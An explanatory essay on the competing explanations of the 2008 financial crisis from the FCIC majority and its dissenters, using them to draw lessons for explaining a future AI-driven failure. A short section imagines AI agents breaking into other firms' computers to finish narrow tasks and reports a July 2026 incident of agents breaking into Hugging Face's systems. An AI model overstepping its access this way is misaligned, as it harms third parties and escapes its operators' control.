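# Explaining a large AI failure: lessons from the disputed causes of the 2008 financial crisis

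## What happened in 2008, and what a failure driven by AI would be

The 2008 financial crisis was a panic among banks, investment funds and other lenders that grew out of losses on American mortgages. It peaked in September 2008, when ten large financial firms failed, nearly failed or had to reorganise, and it turned a mild recession into the deepest in the United States since the Second World War. Official inquiries, regulators and economists agree on most of the events but have never fully agreed on the causes. Anyone who has to explain a large failure of artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to have the same trouble, because some of the people looking for the causes would again have a stake in the answer.

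### House prices, mortgages and the panic

According to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, while household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 per cent of national output. Credit was cheap, and in mid-2003 the main interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was near 1 per cent, its lowest in 45 years. Estimates of how far house prices then fell depend on the index used. *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, puts the peak in mid-2006 and the national fall at more than 30 per cent. Weinberg uses a different index, which peaks in early 2007 and falls by a little over a fifth.

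Rising house prices had pushed many buyers out of the market, and lenders brought them back with riskier loans. Subprime loans went to borrowers with weak credit records. Alt-A loans went to people who often had good credit but gave little documentation of their income or took on some other risk. Lenders and researchers have never agreed on where either category begins. More than three-quarters of the subprime loans made from 2003 to 2007 had a low fixed rate for the first few years and a variable rate afterwards, and many borrowers qualified based only on their ability to pay the low initial rate. They expected to refinance before the payments jumped. That worked while house prices kept rising, and companies such as Countrywide and Washington Mutual lent on that basis in enormous volume.

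The lenders sold most of the loans to firms that pooled them and issued bonds backed by the borrowers' monthly payments. Each pool was divided into slices, or tranches. Holders of the top slice were paid first, and holders of the bottom slice took the first losses. For decades, most of this business had belonged to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs). Congress created them to keep mortgage money flowing, and they were private companies at the time of the boom. In 2005 and 2006, however, more than half of new mortgage bonds were private-label securities, which banks and lenders issued without a GSE guarantee.

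Bankers then pooled the lower slices, which were hard to sell, and cut the pool into new slices, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. About 80 per cent of the new slices received high credit ratings, although everything underneath them was low-rated. The reasoning was that some of the underlying bonds would pay even if others did not, but this held only if the mortgages did not all go bad at once. The rating agencies, the largest of which were Moody's and Standard & Poor's, used models based on data from years in which house prices had never fallen across the whole country. The banks that issued the bonds also paid for the ratings. Investors who wanted more protection could buy credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a bond defaults, from the insurance company AIG.

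Bad bonds led to a panic because of the way their holders had paid for them. Wall Street's five big investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) borrowed heavily and for very short periods. Two forms of this borrowing, repurchase agreements and commercial paper, needed constant renewal. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over bonds as security for cash and usually buys them back the next day. Commercial paper is a short-term promissory note. In an example from the FDIC, a firm that buys $100 of assets with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money has nothing left of its own once the assets fall to $90. In 2007 the big investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for each dollar of capital, and at that ratio a fall of 2.5 per cent wipes out the capital.

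Defaults on risky mortgages began to rise in late 2005. New Century, a leading subprime lender, went bankrupt in April 2007. Rating agencies downgraded mortgage-related securities more than 8,000 times that year, eight times the 2006 figure, and almost 40,000 times in the first nine months of 2008. From August 2007, investors stopped renewing mortgage-backed commercial paper. Firms short of cash sold bonds at whatever price they could get. Accounting rules required other firms to mark their own bonds down to that price, and some of those firms then had to sell as well. On 12 March 2008, clients and trading partners began pulling their money out of Bear Stearns, and the next day it could no longer borrow in the repo market. The Federal Reserve arranged its sale to JPMorgan Chase and supported the deal with a $30 billion loan.

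In September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve rescued AIG. Lenders could not tell which firms held the losses, so they stopped lending to almost everyone. Large firms also failed in Britain, Germany and Iceland, among other countries. US output fell by 4.3 per cent from peak to trough, and unemployment rose from under 5 per cent to 10 per cent. By 2010 about a quarter of American homeowners with a mortgage owed more than their house was worth.

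### Three explanations

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) in 2009 to establish the causes of the crisis. In January 2011, its ten members produced three different accounts.

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, six members appointed by Democrats, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed reckless private finance and weak regulation. It found that firms had bought mortgage securities they never examined, borrowed far too much, and rewarded staff for quick deals, and that regulators had ample power to stop them but did not use it. Its main example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not. It also faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the big investment banks and could have required them to hold more capital. The majority traced these failures to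 thirty years of deregulation, which former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had championed and the financial industry had lobbied for.

Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed government housing policy. In 1992 Congress set affordable-housing goals for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which required a certain share of the mortgages they bought to come from borrowers at or below the median income. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) raised that share over the years. In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) argued that the pressure to meet such requirements lowered lending standards across the market and produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all US mortgages, though other researchers dispute the count. He claimed that the crisis would never have occurred without this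 housing policy. He was not persuaded that weak regulation was a cause, since Congress had tightened the rules for banks in 1991 and many banks failed anyway.

The other three Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, started from global capital flows in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. From the late 1990s, China, other large developing countries and the oil exporters earned more than they spent and lent the surplus to the United States and Europe, where it made borrowing cheap and risky investments attractive. They counted the resulting credit bubble as one of ten essential causes. The others included the housing bubble, deceptive or confusing mortgages, faulty ratings, firms that all made the same bet on housing, thin capital, and finally the panic and the damage it did to the wider economy. They rejected every single-cause explanation as incomplete, but they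 also thought the majority had listed everything that went wrong as though all of it mattered.

Both dissents compare the United States with other countries, but they reach opposite conclusions. Wallison observed that other countries had housing bubbles, some of them larger, but only small housing losses, and concluded that the cause was something peculiar to American mortgages. Hennessey and his co-authors observed that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had bubbles, with quite different mortgage systems, and that big firms failed in Europe under stricter rules than the American ones. They concluded that the main causes were things the countries shared. The disagreement is partly about whether the outcome to explain is mortgage defaults or bank failures.

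None of these accounts was new in 2011. In a newspaper article about their dissent, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas pointed out that two Brookings Institution economists, Martin Baily and Douglas Elliott, had described three common narratives of the crisis in November 2009, when the commission had barely begun. The dispute continued after the commission finished its work. *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (Pollock, 2016) collects talks from a panel at which Philip Wallach, also of Brookings, still counted three competing stories. His three differed slightly from the commission's, because one was the view of the officials who had fought the crisis and regarded its escalation as unforeseeable.

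Wallach explained the stalemate by saying that "Diagnosis is tightly tied to prescription", and the laws at stake support this. If reckless finance and passive regulators caused the crisis, the remedy is more supervision, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought. If housing policy caused it, Dodd-Frank is a mistake. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011), who disapproved of Wallison's part in the inquiry, quoted his view that Congress should instead have reduced or ended the government's role in the mortgage market. If global credit and many other causes combined to produce the crisis, the remedies are mixed. In testimony to Congress, *Statement of Bill Thomas*, Thomas (2011) complained that Dodd-Frank left real problems alone and regulated activities that had little connection to the crisis.

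### How several explanations can each name a real cause

An attribution is a claim about which causes produced a failure and how much each contributed. Most of the difficulty is in judging the size of each contribution.

A but-for cause is something without which the failure would not have happened, or would have been much smaller. One failure can have several. Wallison made a but-for claim about one cause when he called housing policy the "sine qua non" of the crisis. Thomas made the claim about ten causes when he called them "individually necessary and together sufficient". Both could logically be right that housing policy mattered, since a crisis that needed ten things also needed each one.

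It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that bad mortgages alone would have cost the economy 10 units, the banks' reliance on overnight borrowing alone would have cost nothing, and the two together cost 100. Without the bad mortgages there would have been no loss, so a critic of housing policy can correctly attribute all of the damage to them. Without the overnight borrowing the loss would have been 10, so a critic of the banks can correctly attribute 90 per cent of the damage to that borrowing. These shares add up to 190 per cent. Whenever causes multiply each other's effects, there is no single right way to divide the blame, so two honest investigators can publish very different shares without either getting a fact wrong.

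Some explanations are still better than others. The commission's majority accepted that the housing goals had contributed "marginally" to Fannie Mae's risky practices, while Wallison argued that no combination of the other causes would have been enough without government policy. They cannot both be right, but nobody can rerun the years from 1992 to 2008 without the housing goals. The evidence has to come from comparisons between countries, between lenders, and between loans that counted towards the goals and loans that did not. People have long argued about each of these comparisons.

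### What an AI-driven failure would look like

A systemic failure is one that spreads from one organisation or system to many others and disrupts a service the public depends on. It is AI-driven if it would not have happened without the behaviour of AI models, even if other causes contributed more. This definition excludes a crash in the share prices of AI companies, which could do great harm even if every model worked as intended.

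A financial failure driven by AI could begin after many investment funds hand their bond trading to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Most of the agents would run on models from two or three developers. Because those models had learned similar behavior from similar data, the agents would all sell when prices dipped. Their selling would push prices lower and prompt more sales, until there were no buyers and ordinary companies could not raise the cash to pay wages. Each agent would have done roughly what its owner wanted. In 2008, people's decisions and accounting rules had a similar effect over months.

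A failure could also start with AI agents that have a narrow technical task and find that the quickest way to finish it is to break into someone else's computers. They might get into a supplier that hundreds of firms share, and from there into the firms, and payment systems could go down while engineers try to work out what is happening. In July 2026, on a smaller scale, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

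The FCIC majority wrote that the 2008 crisis was the result of "human action and inaction, not of Mother Nature or computer ...". After a failure driven by AI, people would disagree about whether humans or the models caused it. There would be at least six competing explanations, and each would have people who welcomed it.

| Explanation | What an investigator would look for | Who would gain from it |
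|---|---|---|
| The model's learned behaviour | Conduct that nobody instructed and that recurs when someone runs the model again | Developers and deployers who want to call the failure unforeseeable; campaigners who want to halt more capable models |
| The developer's choices | Training methods, skipped tests, an early release, weak containment | Deployers, rival developers, people suing the developer |
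| The deployer's choices | Excessive permissions, no human supervision, ignored warnings | The developer |
| Interaction among many systems | Agents that behave acceptably alone and harmfully together | Every individual firm, since none is at fault |
| An outside attacker | Stolen credentials, planted instructions, traces of an intruder | Developer and deployer alike, now victims; officials who favour a harder line on the suspected state |
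| Missing or badly made rules | Gaps in the law, or rules that pushed firms into the harmful practice | Supporters of regulation if rules were missing, opponents if they were bad |

These can all be true of the same event. In the break-in, the model may have learned to treat a security barrier as one more obstacle, the developer may have known and released it anyway, the deployer may have left passwords within its reach, and no law may have required anyone to check. If any one of the four had been absent, the break-in might not have happened. Each of the firms and parties involved could then blame whichever cause suits it and support its case with accurate evidence, which is harder to rebut than a lie.

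Three obstacles make it hard to reach an explanation of such an event that people believe. One is partisan capture, in which a political party's needs shape the explanation. Wallach described commentators so sure of the prescription that they "work backward to the diagnosis". Partisanship can influence legislators before an inquiry reports. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, signed on to a bill to repeal all of Dodd-Frank about three weeks before the FCIC published its findings.

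Self-exculpation is an implicated institution's explanation that shifts blame away from itself, whether or not the explanation is true. For example, the economist John Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had fed the housing boom by keeping interest rates too low. Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman during the crisis, answered that low rates could account for only a small part of the boom. He clearly had an interest in that answer, but it may also be correct. An AI developer who blames the customer for a failure would also have an interest in that explanation, and it too could be correct, but the developer may be the only party with the records that could settle the question.

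Convergence, the narrowing of expert disagreement as evidence accumulates, was also slow after 2008. In 2012, Foote, Gerardi and Willen were still arguing against the popular story that finance insiders had deceived borrowers and investors. They emphasized instead a belief, shared by both sides of the deals, that house prices would keep rising. In 2013, Weinberg thought that a full understanding might be many years away. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, before the commission it had set up to find the causes had reported any.

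## The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission: one inquiry, three accounts

### How Congress designed the commission

Congress created the FCIC in May 2009, eight months after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, as part of the *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act*, a law mostly about prosecuting mortgage fraud. The commission had supporters in both parties. According to a summary of the act from the time, John Larson, a House Democrat, and Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator, proposed the commission, and the House passed the act by 338 votes to 52.

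Congressional leaders chose the commission's ten members. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, both Democrats, picked three each, and the Republican minority leaders picked two each. Members of Congress and government employees could not serve. Most accounts call all six of the majority's choices Democrats, though PBS NewsHour, in *Financial Crisis Commission Does Strike Some Common Ground* (2011), counted one as an independent. The chairman and vice chairman had to come from different parties. The Democratic leaders chose Phil Angelides, a former California treasurer, as chairman, and the Republican leaders chose Bill Thomas, who had spent 28 years in Congress, as vice chairman.

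Congress let the commission's Republican appointees block subpoenas and staff hires, but not the report's conclusions. The commission could issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, only if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or if a majority including at least one Republican appointee voted for it. The four Republican appointees could therefore block a subpoena together. The chairman and vice chairman also had to hire the director and staff jointly, so Thomas could block a hire. Congress set no such condition for the report, which needed only six votes.

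Congress listed 22 topics for the commission to examine, including fraud, monetary policy, accounting rules, tax, pay, short-selling, credit ratings, risk models and the GSEs. It asked for the "role of" each topic in the crisis but did not ask the commission to rank them. It also told the commission to explain the collapse of every major financial institution that failed between August 2007 and April 2009, or that would probably have failed without exceptional help from the Treasury. The report was due on 15 December 2010.

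The commission received $8 million for its inquiry and later another $1.8 million. Angelides told a hearing in February 2011 that commissioners and staff had interviewed over 700 people, held 19 days of hearings and reviewed millions of pages (transcript in House Committee on Financial Services, *The Final Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, 2011).

The commission had less power abroad. In March 2010 an assistant to Thomas wrote in an email that it had no subpoena power over foreign banks and could not push them too hard. This mattered because three of the Republican appointees later based much of their case on comparisons with other countries. The email appears in the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011). That report is partisan, written to answer Republican criticism, but it quotes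 at length from the commission's internal emails and minutes, and few other sources show the split developing from the inside.

### From a promise of unity to three documents

Angelides and Thomas both had a reputation as aggressive partisans, but they began in mid-2009 by saying that they wanted to follow the example of the 9/11 Commission, whose report on the September 2001 attacks was widely praised. That commission had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Top Republican decries 'partisan environment' of financial crisis inquiry*, but the FCIC did not.

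The first year went fairly well. In November 2009 the commissioners agreed that $8 million would not be enough and sent Thomas to ask Congress for more. Thomas later acknowledged that Angelides had given him a much larger part in the work than the law required.

The first serious quarrel was with Peter Wallison alone, over housing. Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive who, like Wallison, worked at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had written memos arguing that government housing policy had flooded the market with risky loans. Wallison sent them to all the commissioners in March 2010. By the end of that month Thomas's assistant had written that there was "simply no way to make Peter happy" about the staff's reports. In July Wallison complained that the commission had rejected or ignored every expert he had suggested, and told the other members he would not hesitate to file a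 separate statement. In August he gave Pinto a confidential staff memo that analysed Pinto's work using Federal Reserve data. The commission's general counsel concluded that this broke the commission's ethics rules and its confidentiality agreement with the Federal Reserve.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before the commission reported, so anything the commissioners wrote about causes would count for or against an existing law. On 2 November the Republicans won control of the House. The next day Wallison emailed fellow commissioner Douglas Holtz-Eakin that their separate statements should not "undermine the ability of the new House GOP to modify or repeal Dodd-Frank". He sent Thomas a similar message a day later.

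On 17 November the commission announced that a majority had voted to deliver the report in January instead of December. At a meeting on 6 December the six Democratic appointees twice outvoted the four Republicans on how to treat dissents. The majority changed the commission's rules so that dissents would be published "along with" the report instead of "in the report". It also limited dissents in the commercially published book to nine typeset pages per commissioner and set no limit for itself.

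On 15 December, the original deadline, the four Republicans sent the President and Congress their own nine-page "primer" in question-and-answer form. According to the news site Talking Points Memo, they warned about the federal deficit and argued that government policies had pushed borrowers towards mortgage debt. The commission published its report on 27 January 2011, with all six Democratic appointees in favour and all four Republicans against. The Republicans could not agree on a single dissent, and Wallison wrote separately from the other three.

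### The majority: people ignored warnings

The majority's most important finding was that the crisis was avoidable. In its *Conclusions*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed unprepared policy makers and breaches of ethics at every level, as well as reckless finance and weak regulation. It argued that people with the power to act had plenty of warning and did not.

Angelides gave the House committee examples. The FBI warned of widespread mortgage fraud in 2004 and 2005. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought law enforcement, not regulation, was the answer to predatory lending, yet the Federal Reserve referred only three cases to the Justice Department from 2000 to 2006. Citigroup told the public it had $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages on the same day its board learned the figure was $55 billion. AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of subprime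 securities, but its chief executive, finance chief and head of risk did not know it would have to hand over collateral if the securities lost market value.

This is strong evidence of negligence. It is weaker evidence that the crisis was avoidable, because regulators might have failed to stop it even if they had used their powers. Ed Royce, a Republican on the committee, argued that the Federal Reserve had held interest rates below inflation for four years, and that no regulator could have contained the effects of so much cheap money. Angelides replied that cheap money did not have to cause a crisis, but became dangerous when combined with poor lending standards, banks that borrowed up to 40 times their capital, and a $13 trillion market outside normal bank supervision. Regulators could have changed some of those conditions, which on his account made the crisis avoidable.

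### Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas: ten essential causes

Hennessey and colleagues listed their ten causes in roughly chronological order, from the global credit bubble to the panic's damage to the wider economy. They also distinguished two ways in which many firms could get into trouble at once. Some firms endangered the system because their sudden collapse would have inflicted losses on their trading partners, while other, unconnected firms failed at about the same time because they had made the same losing bet.

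Hennessey and colleagues wrote of the majority's almost 550 pages, "When everything is important, nothing is." They used their comparison with other countries to separate essential causes from incidental ones. They asked why banks also failed in ten European countries if Wall Street's political influence in Washington was essential, and how American mortgage bonds could explain housing bubbles abroad. Thomas made the same point about types of firm in his testimony. Banks, insurers, credit unions, hedge funds and pension funds had all got into trouble, so he doubted that the rules for any one type could be an essential cause.

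This comparison was the closest any of the three accounts came to a test for causes. It is useful, but the European failures were not independent of the American ones. The dissenters themselves observed that several German banks had taken on too much American housing risk, so a purely American cause could have brought down a bank in Germany. The comparison works much better for the housing bubbles, since American mortgages did not cause Spaniards to overpay for houses in Spain.

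The dissenters' list is also hard to reconcile with their standard. The tenth cause, that the financial crisis caused an economic crisis, is part of the outcome. The seventh and eighth describe two ways in which firms failed, and the dissenters say these operated in different cases, so it is not obvious that the crisis needed both. They were more candid than most about the dispute over whether the Federal Reserve had kept interest rates too low, which they called unresolved.

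The three dissenters blamed irresponsible lending at Countrywide and ineffective supervision of AIG, both of which people could have changed. The Los Angeles Times therefore went too far when it reported that their dissent made the crisis "an unavoidable result of global economic factors". The dissenters rejected the narrower claim, made by the majority, that stricter American rules and more aggressive American supervisors would have been enough to prevent the crisis.

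The two sides were closer on foreign money than either admitted. The majority concluded that excess capital need not cause a crisis by itself, and the dissenters wrote that capital inflows alone could not explain the credit bubble. Both thought other conditions were also needed. The majority emphasised conditions that officials in Washington could have controlled, while the dissenters emphasised those that many countries had in common. Both choices are reasonable, but the majority's is more useful for deciding what American regulators should do next, and the dissenters' for explaining why so many countries got into trouble at once.

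### Wallison: housing policy

Wallison thought both of the other accounts had missed the main cause. His case depended on Pinto's count of risky loans, which other researchers dispute because they define a risky loan differently. He also blamed the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods where they take deposits. The other nine commissioners disagreed. The majority found that loans covered by the CRA in low- and moderate-income areas were half as likely to default as similar loans from independent mortgage companies, which the law did not cover. Hennessey and his co-authors wrote that the CRA was not a significant cause. Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the House committee, emphasised this 9–1 split because some Republicans in Congress blamed the CRA heavily.

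Frank also read out a passage in which, by his account, Wallison criticised the other Republican dissent. Wallison argued that if bank managers all over the world had failed, the government would have to oversee them, and that this was the reasoning behind Dodd-Frank. He also thought the claim about managers was implausible, but here he was objecting to the policy it would justify, which has no bearing on whether the managers failed.

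### What the three accounts shared

All ten commissioners agreed that American lenders had lowered their standards and that losses on the resulting mortgages had set off the crisis. PBS NewsHour found more common ground between the majority and the three-member dissent. Both faulted the mortgage lenders and the firms that packaged the loans, and blamed the rating agencies for making bad securities look safe. Neither accepted housing policy as the main explanation. However, Hennessey and his co-authors thought badly designed housing policies had helped create unsound mortgages, and the majority counted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as contributors.

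They also relied on the same evidence. Hennessey and his co-authors complimented the staff and wrote that the investigation had helped shape their conclusions. Angelides was almost right when he told the House committee that nobody had challenged the facts in the report. The exception was Wallison, who disputed the number of risky loans, on which his whole explanation depended.

### Complaints about the process

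Thomas thought the commission was partisan from the start because its structure guaranteed six votes to one side. He alleged that staff spent too much time looking for embarrassing documents to support headlines, and that someone repeatedly leaked inaccurate accounts of private meetings to embarrass the minority. He testified that the Republicans first saw the majority's final findings four days before the final vote. He also objected that some 400 pages separated the majority's findings from the dissents in the published book, which Frank dismissed as a matter of typography. The page limit was more serious, because it led Hennessey and his co-authors to cut several topics they thought deserved fuller treatment.

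In *How the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Suppressed Dissent*, a reply reposted by the blog Institutional Economics, Wallison wrote that the chairman, Angelides, had intended from the start to blame private greed and weak regulation and to clear housing policy. He also wrongly told the House committee that the other commissioners had never received Pinto's research, which he had emailed to them himself. Commission staff estimated that they had spent about 12 hours in meetings and interviews with Pinto and about 20 hours on his documents. They also discussed his analysis in the report.

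Wallison's complaint has some merit. The staff began building a database of individual mortgages to count the risky loans themselves, but abandoned it as infeasible after deciding that the Federal Reserve's summary figures were enough to assess Pinto's main claim. They did examine the claim, but not with the best data they had considered.

The Democrats had complaints too, mostly about leaks. Wallison had given the memo to Pinto, and AEI put Wallison's dissent on its website the day before the official release, against a commission resolution. Thomas's assistant had also been sending internal information to Alex Brill, who ran a political consultancy and advised the law firm where Thomas worked. When Brill mentioned that a friend represented Citigroup and that the bank was worried about an upcoming hearing, the assistant told him how Citigroup was likely to come across. Democratic staff on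 the House Oversight Committee found no sign that Brill had passed this on to clients, but also no sign that he had ever signed a confidentiality agreement.

The complaint about control of the staff was weaker. Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, had complained in July 2010 that senior staff had extensive ties to Democratic politics. But Thomas had jointly approved the hiring, and the director organised the staff by task rather than by party, except for the personal assistants of the chairman and vice chairman.

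### Congress investigates its own commission

The Republicans controlled the House when its Financial Services Committee heard testimony on 16 February 2011. Patrick McHenry, a Republican, said that three opinions from ten commissioners cast doubt on the majority's objectivity, and he compared the report to a "clipping service" for books already in print. Steve Stivers, another Republican, said that only Congress would pass a solution and then study the problem. Frank answered that Ben Bernanke and Henry Paulson, both appointed by President Bush, had urged Congress to move quickly. Maxine Waters, a Democrat, feared that some of her colleagues would rewrite the history of the crisis to undermine Dodd-Frank.

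Issa's investigation had begun in July 2010, less than two weeks after Dodd-Frank passed the Senate. One reason he gave was that Democrats had pushed the law through before the commission finished. He suspected financial mismanagement, conflicts of interest among Democratic members and staff, and an unlawful delay to the report. The Democratic staff replied that both parties had agreed to the extra money and that commissions often report late. Their examples included a Medicare commission co-chaired by Thomas, which had reported 15 days late. But they did not identify any legal authority for the delay.

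By July 2011, Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagreed about why the commission had split along party lines. In May, Issa, by then the committee's chairman, had asked to interview Angelides, another Democratic commissioner and two senior staff. Democrats asked the committee to interview Thomas and Wallison as well, but Issa refused. He then indefinitely postponed the hearing he had planned for 13 July, and the Democratic staff published their report that day.

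### The commission's records

The commission was unusually open with its evidence. It published nearly 2,000 documents, along with recordings, transcripts or summaries of more than 300 interviews, most of them between the report's release on 27 January 2011 and the end of its work on 13 February. Stanford University's Rock Center for Corporate Governance took over the commission's website, whose *Get The Report* page has the report, both dissents, the commissioners' votes and the list of witnesses. The commission deposited its other materials at the National Archives.

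The commission published confidential documents despite a regulator's objection. It had signed at least 69 confidentiality agreements, all of which allowed it to disclose material in its report or at hearings if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or a majority voted to. In January 2011 the commissioners unanimously authorised the director and the lawyers to overrule objections case by case. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, objected to the release of its examination reports on several large banks. It warned that disclosure could destabilise the banks and prompt lawsuits, but when Issa and McHenry asked what problems the release had caused, it named no specific one. In one of the documents, a letter of February 2008, the OCC told Citigroup that its board and senior managers had not ensured effective, independent risk management, which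 investors could not have learned from the letter at the time because it was confidential.

Politicians were among the first to use the records. The Oversight Committee obtained more than 400,000 emails, drafts and other internal papers, and the Democratic staff used them mainly against the Republican commissioners. A U.S. Senate (2011) hearing record reprints the commission's staff report on the mortgage crisis, its memo on housing data, and a statement by Wallison.

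### Did appointment by party cause the split?

Thomas blamed the way Congress had set up the commission. He thought the members' disagreements on substance were too small to rule out a bipartisan report. The question may instead have been too broad for any ten people to agree on, whoever had appointed them.

The commission's own votes help to separate the two.

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
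| November 2009 | Ask Congress for more money | Unanimous |
| 17 November 2010 | Adopt a procedure for publishing confidential documents | 9–0 |
| 6 December 2010 | Move dissents from "in" to "along with" the report | 6–4 |
| 6 December 2010 | Limit the length of dissents in the published book | 6–4 |
| January 2011 | Adopt the majority's report | 6–4 |
| 24 January 2011 | Let staff overrule objections to publishing documents | Unanimous |

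Thomas told the House committee that the 6–4 votes came late, once the Democrats were about to lose their majority in the House. That fits the table, but cooperation had not broken down completely. On 24 January the commissioners voted unanimously to publish the evidence, even though they could no longer agree on what it meant or where to print their disagreement.

Party explains the 6–4 vote well, because some members should have crossed over if the breadth of the question had been the only problem, and none did. But it doesn't explain the third account well. House Republicans wanted to repeal Dodd-Frank, and Issa had been blaming federal housing policy since 2009, so a purely partisan group of four would have signed Wallison's dissent, but the other three refused. Their disagreement also began well before the election. Wallison had been threatening to write separately since July 2010, and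 Holtz-Eakin wrote to Thomas that August that Wallison "overplays the mortgage issue".

The breadth of the mandate did cause a different problem. A commission required to report on the role of 22 topics will tend to conclude that most of them contributed to the crisis, so the list of failures that Hennessey and his co-authors objected to came partly from Congress. The range of topics also gave every commissioner something to emphasise, and each party's leaders had picked people whose emphasis they could guess. Wallison, for example, had helped develop the Reagan administration's proposals for deregulating finance, so his view of Dodd-Frank can't have surprised anyone.

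The voting rule probably mattered more than either side's critics acknowledged. The two parties did agree where the law required both to consent, as in hiring. But the majority had six sure votes for the report, so it had little reason to bargain over the conclusions, and the minority had little to gain by continuing to negotiate. Thomas contrasted the FCIC with commissions that needed a supermajority, though he conceded that this was "very difficult to do". An inquiry that needs votes from both sides may produce a bland report, or none. Three clear accounts are arguably more useful, since readers can see where they conflict.

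The 9/11 Commission cannot settle the matter, because it differed from the FCIC in two ways. Its membership was balanced, and it had to explain an attack by known attackers, a much narrower question than why a financial system failed. A US Senate subcommittee and a commission in Iceland are closer comparisons, because both investigated the financial crisis and each produced a single account.

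## How many risky mortgages were there? A dispute over definitions

Edward Pinto, whose figure Wallison relied on, counted 26.7 million subprime and Alt-A loans in June 2008. Other counts of risky mortgages were far smaller. Min (2011), in *Faulty Conclusions Based on Shoddy Foundations*, compared Pinto's figure with the 4.58 million that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, found at the end of 2009. Min worked for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so he was no more neutral than Pinto. But most of the gap exists because Pinto and the GAO were counting different things, and has little to do with politics or arithmetic.

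### Which loans Pinto added

*The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, states that the mortgage industry had no consistent definition of subprime. Researchers often counted a loan as subprime if the lender, or the bank that put it into a bond, had labeled it subprime. Pinto objected that the people who kept the databases still labeled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's loans prime out of custom, because the two companies had once bought only prime loans.

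Pinto sorted loans by their characteristics instead. Most importantly, he counted any borrower with a FICO score below 660 as subprime, whatever the lender called the loan. FICO is a credit score from 300 to 850 that most American mortgage lenders use. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee in December 2008, he estimated that there were 15 million subprime borrowers, of whom the industry reported 5 million as subprime and 10 million as prime. His later count of 27 million also included Alt-A loans and loans for more than 90 per cent of a house's value.

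He then sorted the 27 million by who was responsible for them. In a newspaper article that Min quotes, Wallison attributed 12 million to the GSEs and 5 million to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for lower-income households, and other government agencies. Another 2.2 million came from banks covered by the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) and lenders in a HUD programme. By this count, government policy was responsible for more than 19 million loans, about 72 per cent of the total.

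*Made-Up Definitions*, a 2011 post about these figures on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, complained that Pinto had invented his definition of subprime. That is only partly fair. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) pointed out that federal bank regulators had treated a credit score below 660 as a sign of a subprime borrower. The regulators' other signs were several recent missed payments, a past foreclosure or bankruptcy, and debt payments that took up half of the borrower's income. But Pinto did choose to let the 660 line override the lender's label on every loan in the country, and to add the loans with small down payments.

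The GAO's count is a poor check on Pinto's. The GAO says it used a commercial database of securitised nonprime loans and counted only those made from 2000 to 2007 that were still active. The database covered the private-label market, so the GAO's total could not include the loans at the centre of the dispute, which the GSEs held or guaranteed. The GAO's figure also dates from eighteen months after Pinto's, and by then many of the worst loans had ended in foreclosure.

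### One loan in two categories

Suppose a borrower with a credit score of 650 puts down 20 per cent, documents her income and takes a thirty-year fixed-rate loan, which Fannie Mae buys. The loan is prime by the industry's labels but subprime by Pinto's rule, so whether Fannie Mae has financed a subprime mortgage depends on the definition.

Across millions of loans, the choice of definition changes who seems to have caused the crisis. If only labelled loans count, most risky lending happened in the private-label market, where no housing goals applied, so Wall Street seems responsible. If Pinto's loans count too, the government had a hand in most risky lending, and the cause seems to lie in Washington instead.

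The proportion of risky loans at the GSEs also depends on the definition. In October 2008 Credit Union Times (2008) reported that 17 per cent of GSE loans were nonprime, because the GSEs used only the 660 rule. This roughly agrees with later data from FHFA, the GSEs' regulator, which show that 84 per cent of the mortgages the GSEs acquired from 2001 to 2008 went to borrowers with scores above 660. In December 2008 Pinto told Congress that the right figure was 34 per cent, because he also counted Alt-A and other nonprime loans. Half of his total comes from the rules he added to the credit score.

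### How often the loans went bad

The commission's staff reasoned that if the loans Pinto had reclassified were as risky as subprime loans, they should have gone bad about as often. To test this, they compared GSE loans with loans in private-label securities among borrowers with credit scores below 660. They counted a loan as seriously delinquent if the borrower was at least 90 days behind or the lender had begun foreclosure. At the end of 2008, 6.2 per cent of the GSE loans were seriously delinquent, against 28.3 per cent of the private-label loans.

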